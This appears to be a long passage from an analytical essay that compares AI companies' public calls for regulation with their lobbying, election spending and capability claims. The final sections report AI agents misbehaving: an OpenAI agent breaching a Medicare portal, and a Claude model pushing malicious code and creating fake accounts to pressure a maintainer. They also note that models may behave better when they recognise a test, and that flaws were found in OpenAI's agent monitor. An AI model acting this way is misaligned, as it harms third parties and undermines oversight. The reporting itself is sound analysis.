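### Anthropic's explanation

Cimino answered the critics within days. According to the statement Mowshowitz quotes, federal policymakers had wanted to know what Anthropic's ideas would look like as a bill, so the company shared a draft with a few offices already working on the subject. The draft left out some things the company wanted, such as the proposals in Amodei's essay on pacing, because they were too new to put into legal language.

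He defended preemption mainly by arguing that it should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He gave nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices as precedents. The draft kept state laws on child protection and whistleblowers, kept the right to sue under state common law, and resolved ambiguous wording in the states' favour. He also argued that some members of Congress would be reluctant to vote for any AI law that didn't limit regulation somewhere. If he is right, a bill without preemption might fail and leave the country with no federal rules.

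Cimino said that the power to block a model was substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. But he accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government could never stop a model in a real emergency. He also thought it was probably time to reconsider the risk thresholds. He promised to revise the preemption language, which he called "not precise enough", and to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model.

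Mowshowitz replied that a bill that a company circulates is a request, and that opponents will bargain it down. Suppose 0 stands for no rules and 10 for the strictest, and Congress tends to settle halfway between the two sides. If the industry's opponents of regulation open at 0 and Anthropic opens at 8, the result is 4. If Anthropic opens at 4 because it thinks 4 is realistic, the result is 2. A company might still open low if legislators would ignore an 8, which is roughly the argument Cimino made about preemption. That argument doesn't explain why Anthropic let evaluators certify themselves, when the FRONTIER Act already had bipartisan sponsors and set standards for evaluators.

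In December Amodei went further than Cimino. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the text, which he described as less than a formal bill. He said his staff had exceeded their task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that the language on preemption was too broad. He mentioned his earlier work on AI laws in several states and said he would personally join the company's lobbying in the coming months. He also said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed.

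If Amodei never read the draft, it reveals little about what he believes or wants. It is still evidence of the company's conduct, because the legislative offices that received it had no reason to think the company's chief executive disagreed with it. It is also odd that he hadn't read it, since in September he had warned that a swarm of AI agents might take over the internet within a year, and in the same period his company was suggesting wording to Congress for a law to prevent such things. The EconoTimes report includes no admission from him about the court procedure or the evaluators, which critics disliked as much as preemption.

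Amodei had partly corrected the clause on evaluators by then. In his November essay, he called for government agencies, or testers they license, to examine the models. That is close to what he wanted in June and much stricter than the draft. The change suggests that the draft was either a mistake or a position the company could no longer defend once people had seen it. Hashim complained that Anthropic should not have needed public pushback to improve the bill. Anthropic had circulated the text confidentially, which strengthens that complaint.

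### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic had another reason to limit the government's power over models. The Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on how the government could use Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that Anthropic published its June proposal while it was fighting that designation in court. A government that wanted to punish the company could do so much more effectively if it could block its next model, and it could give safety as the reason.

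The courts had partly protected Anthropic. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), reports that a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. A federal appeals court accepted the government's security argument and upheld another, which the Pentagon had made under a different law. A company with that experience might well want a judge to examine the government's evidence afresh.

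Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a "capricious executive branch" had singled it out, but he does not think this excuses the draft. He quotes Mowshowitz's remark that Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether it can enforce them against everyone. Mowshowitz takes seriously the danger that the government will abuse its power, and thinks it has already shown it can stop a model without a proper procedure, as it did with Anthropic's Fable 5. He would prefer that the government have a formal power to act at once and that the company be able to challenge the action quickly in court.

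Fear of arbitrary power explains some clauses much better than others. It fits the requirement for a court order, the instruction not to defer and the ban on action by other agencies. It might also explain why Anthropic didn't want the Commerce Department to set standards or license evaluators, since a hostile official could refuse to license an evaluator that the company trusted. But an official would find it harder to target one lab with a standard that applies to all of them than with a decision about a single model, and a right of appeal would protect evaluators from unfair treatment.

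The same fear does not explain the displacement of state laws. A company that distrusts the federal government has little reason to take safety powers away from California and leave them with Washington. Cimino's point about votes in Congress explains it better, as does the convenience of having one set of rules. The dispute also does not explain why the court should consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it available. An honest judge could consider both harms and still protect Anthropic from a vindictive official.

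## What the companies did when bills were on the table

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated is a single company's document. Since 2022, legislators in Europe, Washington and several American states have considered other AI laws, and the labs' lobbying on those laws can be compared with what the labs were asking for in public.

### Europe's AI Act

In May and June 2023, Altman toured world capitals calling for global AI regulation while the European Union was finishing the AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), which draws on documents Time obtained about OpenAI's dealings with the EU, reports that three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022 and that the company sent a seven-page white paper that September. The draft law placed strict duties on "high risk" systems, including transparency, traceability and human oversight.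 OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, should not count as high-risk merely because someone could use them in risky ways. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for the heaviest duties to fall on companies that apply a model to a high-risk task, rather than on those that build it.

OpenAI also asked officials to drop an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting exam questions. The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment, included an exemption close to the one OpenAI wanted, and didn't treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It gave powerful general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights. Much larger companies also wanted some of these changes, so the outcome doesn't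 prove that OpenAI caused them.

OpenAI wrote the white paper eight months before Altman asked senators for licences, which weakens the charge of hypocrisy. He also wanted licences only for models above a certain level of capability, and a company can want strict rules for dangerous models and light ones for a model that drafts job descriptions. But in May 2023 Altman was still saying that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, though he soon withdrew the warning. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff never explained what good regulation would look like. Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that the company boasted of its safety measures but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum.

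### California's SB 1047

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to follow written safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. OpenAI (2024) wrote to him on 21 August to oppose the bill. It argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models, because federal agencies had the expertise to deal with chemical, biological and nuclear risks and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation.

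In the letter, OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. One would have given congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and the third trained more people in AI. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a lab to pass a test or pay for harm it caused. Fifteen months earlier, Altman had asked Congress for an agency that could take away a lab's licence.

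Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was slightly unfair, because OpenAI did object to letting California's attorney general and a new state board enforce the rules. But it suggested no amendment that would have resolved this objection while keeping the bill's duties.

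Some opponents of SB 1047 did not sell AI models. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House committee responsible for AI, told Wiener in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that she rarely commented on state bills but felt obliged to comment on this one. OpenAI quoted her fear that companies would "simply not release models in California". She represented part of Silicon Valley, so she was not entirely detached, but her opposition shows that someone could dislike the bill without wanting to protect a lab's profits.

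Google and Meta also objected to the bill, while Musk said that California should probably pass it. In July, Anthropic said it would support the bill only if Wiener amended it. Among other changes, it wanted him to remove the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain. Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

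Anthropic did better than OpenAI on the test of conduct, because it stated its objections and moved towards support once Wiener had met most of them. It also weakened the bill, as OpenAI had weakened legislation in Brussels.

### The attempt to stop state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. The *Financial Times* reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were urging the Senate to keep the ban. Two years earlier, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had endorsed licences for the most capable models. Amodei opposed the ban in *The New York Times*, calling ten years far too long when AI was changing so fast.

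OpenAI had made a similar request in March, when it suggested in its proposals for the White House's AI plan that labs should get relief from state laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. In May, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, though he had asked for roughly that in 2023.

The Senate removed the ban on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Supporters tried again later that year, and NOTUS reports that the ban failed twice in Congress in 2025. The episode is strong evidence of what the companies preferred, because a company that wanted binding rules but disliked a patchwork of state laws could have asked for a federal standard as part of the deal. It is weaker evidence against any single company, since lobbyists often represent several clients and the labs did not publish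 what they told senators.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Wiener returned with SB 53, a narrower bill that required labs to disclose their safety practices. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom suggesting that California treat a lab as compliant if it had a testing agreement with the federal government or had signed Europe's code of practice for general-purpose models. This would have spared labs duplicate paperwork but also let a voluntary agreement substitute for a state law. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it at the end of that month.

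The companies' positions are easiest to compare on the European code, published in July 2025, because each had to decide whether to sign it. The code describes how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. So xAI has supported safety rules more often than its reputation might suggest, although it sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring developers to disclose their training data.

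New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores, in June 2025. At the time, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said that the company had no official position and that the bill was too broad and might harm smaller companies. Amodei later listed it among the laws that Anthropic helped to pass. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the bill closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. When she signed it in December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it while asking for a federal law. The negotiations were over by then, so the companies risked little by supporting it.

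### Illinois

In April 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill to limit AI developers' liability for disasters. The bill would have protected a developer whose model contributed to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, as long as the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said the approach focused on reducing serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill.

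Even with its exception for recklessness, the bill would have protected labs that were merely careless. Suppose a lab carelessly skips a $5 million test that would probably have revealed a fault, and the fault causes $2 billion in damage. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims could sue because a careful company would have run the test. Under the bill, they would have to show that the lab knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The shield would also have applied only to the worst disasters, the ones the labs' leaders say they fear most.

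Another Illinois bill, SB 315, became law in July. It adds outside audits to the disclosure required elsewhere. Anthropic says it helped pass the bill, which would be consistent with its opposition to the liability bill.

| Text | Who sought stricter rules | Who sought looser rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | None of the six companies | OpenAI, Google, Microsoft | Parliament left general-purpose models out of the high-risk category |
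| SB 1047, 2024 | Musk; Anthropic, after winning amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Vetoed |
| Federal ban on state AI laws, 2025 | Anthropic | Google, Meta, Microsoft; OpenAI asked for similar relief | Removed by the Senate, 99–1 |
| European code of practice, 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed; xAI signed one chapter | Meta refused | Published; signing is voluntary |
| SB 53, 2025 | Anthropic | OpenAI asked for other ways to comply | Signed |
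| RAISE Act, 2025 | Anthropic and OpenAI, at signing | Anthropic criticised an earlier text | Signed, with lower fines |
| Illinois, 2026 | Anthropic, against the liability bill and for SB 315 | OpenAI, for the liability bill | SB 315 became law |

### How much opposition proves

A company may oppose a bad bill in good faith. Suppose a company that really wants regulation would oppose 40% of bills because they are badly written, and one that is only pretending would oppose 80%. If we first think the two are equally likely, one act of opposition raises the chance that the company is pretending to two in three. Three independent acts would raise it to eight in nine.

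A lab's decisions about different bills are rarely independent. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and asked for relief from state laws the next year. Its main argument both times was that the federal government should set the rules. A sincere belief in national regulation could explain both decisions, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence about OpenAI's sincerity than either one alone.

The alternative a company offers to a bill it opposes is more informative. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's alternatives to state laws were mainly voluntary, and in Illinois it supported a bill that would have reduced its own liability. A preference for federal law does not easily explain this record by itself. OpenAI's proposals became firmer in 2026, so its earlier record may be a weaker guide to its current position.

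The evidence is also uneven across companies, and those with less of a public record may have lobbied just as hard. We know a lot about OpenAI because Time obtained its white paper and the company signed its letter to Wiener. Google, Meta and Microsoft could leave much of the work to trade associations, which oppose bills without their members having to sign anything. On federal lobbying forms, companies must list the bills they lobbied on and what they spent, but not which side they took.

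### Election money

In the 2026 midterms, the companies and their leaders also tried to influence who would write the next laws. They mainly used super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate their spending with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Anthropic backs a rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

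The first two columns of figures below come from the writer Molly White's tracker, on the Citation Needed pages *Leading the Future* and *Public First*. The *Public First* page dates from October, so it leaves out the end of the campaign.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, venture capitalists ($50 million); Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Anthropic ($20 million, to the parent nonprofit); six Anthropic employees, including Amodei ($3.2 million) |
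| Spending on races | $37.6 million in 50 races | $23.3 million in 14 races |
| Largest contest | $8.2 million against Bores | $13.2 million for Bores |

AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

Brockman's gift is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's public position. In November 2026 he, as the company's president, and Altman signed its call for limits on superintelligence. Yet Brockman and his wife had given $25 million to a network that spent more against the co-author of the RAISE Act, a law OpenAI had welcomed, than on any other candidate. The money was the couple's own, so it is better evidence about Brockman than about OpenAI.

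OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to an AI super PAC, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff he had no plans to give the other half, and called the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) uses internal messages to describe the pressure that staff had put on him. The word "distraction" suggests that he found the gift troublesome, not that he had come to disagree with its purpose.

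Anthropic's gift went to Public First Action, a nonprofit that need not name its donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the group from spending the gift on elections. This condition limits less than it seems to, because money is interchangeable. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker, puts the nonprofit's other income at $30 million from undisclosed sources. If the group wanted to spend $20 million on issue campaigns and $30 million on elections, it could use Anthropic's money for the campaigns and the other income for the elections. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) lists almost $8 million from the nonprofit to the network's Republican arm alone.

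The gift supports candidates who favour rules that would bind Anthropic, which is what a sincere company would do. But it equals only about 0.03% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's recent rate, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. Critics also suspect that the rules would suit Anthropic's business. The employees' gifts are stronger evidence of belief. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI complaining about its safety culture and now works at Anthropic, gave at least $400,000. Another technical employee gave $999,900.

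**The Bores race.** The two networks opposed each other directly in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Sledge found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated an author of the RAISE Act without electing an opponent of regulation. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

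Such spending can influence legislators even where it doesn't change an election result. A state legislator who sees $8 million spent against a colleague may decide not to sponsor a similar bill, and nobody will count that bill as a defeat. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) concluded that June's primaries had hardly silenced candidates who wanted safety rules. Fortune (2026) also put spending by the side favouring regulation at nearly $28 million at that point, against $22 million from groups such as Leading the Future.

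Both networks had high win rates in the primaries. CNBC counted 25 wins and one loss among the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, with two races still to come. Bores was the only Public First candidate to have lost. These rates mean little if the candidates would have won anyway. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how such groups give fairly small sums to near-certain winners, both to earn the candidates' loyalty and to improve the groups' own records.

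The groups did worse in harder races. Among competitive races in November, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Estimates of its spending range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, partly because some include the primary. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First spent $960,000 supporting a Republican in an Alabama primary, and he lost in November. It also spent $600,000 opposing a Colorado congressman, who lost.

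Public First, quoted by Stan, reads too much into the results when it calls them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Most Republicans backed by either network lost, and Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) stresses anger about data centres, which voters rejected in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Someone who votes against a data centre because of electricity bills may have no view on tests for frontier models. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

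Meta concentrated its political money on the states, where most AI laws were passing. The same unsigned tracker lists four Meta committees. Two held $65 million but were dormant in June, and the other two, in Texas and Illinois, had spent only $1.9 million. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes groups on both sides of the argument moving into state elections. Meta's money is weaker evidence of insincerity than Brockman's, because Meta had asked for much less regulation.

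**What the filings leave out.** Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April. The tracker found $80.8 million in its super PACs' filings for the whole campaign. The announced total included money raised by nonprofits that need not disclose their donors, and perhaps pledges that donors later broke. The network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules. Any donor, including the largest, may therefore have given more than the filings show.

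### The White House commitments

The labs have also made promises that no law required. In July 2023, seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and disclosure, and nine more joined later. For *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

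OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where they averaged 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on it, so the other five averaged about 54%.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues could grade only public information and a lab has good reasons not to publish details of its security. However, a lab could hire an outside auditor and publish only the conclusion. OpenAI's first place also complicates the evidence from the state bills, since OpenAI lobbied for voluntary arrangements and did best at showing that it had kept one. The low average is still a reason to doubt that voluntary promises can replace a law, especially for companies that face less public attention than OpenAI.

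### Critics and dissenting staff

In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Musk over its plan to become a more conventional company. Its lawyers subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. One was Encode, which was campaigning for SB 53. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home in August with a demand for documents, including his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. The head of another group, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for a list of every journalist and congressional office the group had spoken to about the restructuring.

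Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Subpoenas to outside groups are ordinary in large lawsuits, and a secret payment from Musk would have been relevant. But OpenAI didn't need Calvin's messages about a state bill to find out whether Musk had funded Encode. Calvin said Musk had not funded Encode's work, and he refused to hand over the messages. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

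A subpoena can hurt a small group even if a court later narrows it. If answering one takes 200 hours of a lawyer's time at $500 an hour, it costs $100,000. That is trivial to OpenAI but may be a large part of a small charity's budget. We can't tell whether OpenAI intended that effect, but Encode received its subpoena while California's legislature was still considering SB 53, which OpenAI wanted to change.

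On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported that, according to OpenAI, an investigation had found the three had broken its policies on sensitive information. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That would also affect outside evaluators, who depend on employees being willing to talk to them.

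Both accounts could be partly true. A lab needs rules about sensitive information, particularly when a leak might help someone steal or misuse a model, but it may enforce them more strictly against employees whose disclosures embarrass it. To tell whether OpenAI did so here, an outsider would need to see what the researchers sent to METR and how the company had treated similar breaches by staff who did not work on safety.

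## Whether the capability claims hold up when outsiders test them

METR, the evaluator at issue in Korbak's dismissal, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether AI was speeding up AI research there. The answer matters because Amodei's case for pacing depends on the claim that models have begun to help build their successors.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

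According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and staff use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not try out the unreleased models itself.

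Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, the kind that a program or another model can grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

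METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, it would be only about 1.2 times the old pace without AI.

Anthropic's staff gave a much larger number. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how both numbers could be right. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

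1. Models improve through more computation and through better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two to four without extra help from computation, algorithms must contribute three.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour.
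3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times the original amount.

The match with the staff's answers is suggestive, but people judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Readers must take much of METR's assessment on trust. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. A company would withhold such details whether it feared a race or wanted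 to protect trade secrets. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would allow a check without publishing anything useful to rivals.

METR also disclosed some threats to its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and capabilities. That split would have been better evidence of the company's priorities than any estimate of its speed.

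### What Anthropic had said in August

Anthropic wrote in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

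*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". That fits poorly with the theory that labs exaggerate to impress investors. However, Anthropic had another reason to prefer a number below two. Its safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

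On 10 November Anthropic told investors, in its amended offering documents, that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A company that wanted to postpone that moment would have worded the August report much as Anthropic did. But Anthropic gave METR the private version, and it probably would not have done so if it had been determined to hide the difference.

Anthropic's February report had the opposite fault of reaching a sound conclusion from poor evidence. METR (2026) agreed in May that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a "no".

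### The hacking claims for Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to a program's developers, in every major operating system and web browser. The head of its red team, which looks for dangerous abilities, told Axios that the model could find "tens of thousands" (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026). Anthropic withheld the details because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. That was responsible, but it meant outsiders couldn't check the total.

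The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview on puzzles that required breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden file. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

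AISI found that the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial network, but that a later version completed it in three of ten attempts and the company network simulation in six of ten. Both simulated networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network, because nobody was defending them and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system.

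*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploitation, whereas Anthropic had also claimed a leap in finding flaws.

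The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits for the model, and a cheaper model might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on looking. The startup AISLE said even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

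The best comparison comes from curl, a widely used program whose maintainers had already checked it with other AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced at finding problems than the earlier tools. One well-inspected program can't represent all software, but a real leap should have shown on a target like this. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that its advantage lies in exploiting flaws, judging their severity and raising fewer false alarms.

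Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes the security firm VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. By November, VulnCheck had counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a fix. That low rate is better evidence of the maintainers' workload than of the model's ability. A fix is good evidence that a flaw was real, but an unfixed report may be either a serious flaw that maintainers haven't reached or a false alarm. If half of the outstanding reports were wrong, about 2,650 real flaws would remain, which is enough to support "thousands" but far short of "tens of thousands". The low rate of fixes does weaken Anthropic's other claim, that the model would give defenders a lasting advantage.

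### A disputed discovery and a checked proof

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial machinery that scientists use to edit genes. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them.

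Mestre's complaint supports the claim that the enzyme system exists, since another group had also found it. But it casts doubt on how much of the work the agents did by themselves, which is what matters for a claim about AI. Outsiders would need the full record of the agents' instructions to settle that. The importance of the discovery is also uncertain, because in early October nobody knew what the system does.

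A mathematical claim can be much easier to check. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The proof is in a formal language, so a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before it. Readers only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem, without having to trust OpenAI or the agents. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies, but this dispute over credit doesn't affect whether the proof is correct.

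### Agents that attacked outside systems

The labs had long warned that AI agents might do harmful things nobody had asked for. In 2026 agents did so outside the laboratory, most notoriously in the Hugging Face incident in July, after which OpenAI paused some training. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of the most serious, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

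Another case happened in July, when AISI, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how AISI then replayed the scenario many times. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real and unrelated person, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. A model's answers about right and wrong therefore do not reliably predict what it will do. Newer Claude models attacked less but more often remarked that they were being tested, so they may have behaved better partly because they recognised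 the test. AISI was investigating an accident in its own test, so it had some reason to emphasise the model's conduct over its own precautions. Anthropic, which had the opposite incentive, called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, Bot Mutiny reports.

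These incidents show that agents sometimes attack outside systems without being asked to, but they don't confirm Amodei's much larger fear of a swarm taking over the internet, a forecast that can't be checked until 2027.

### Forecasts that have come due

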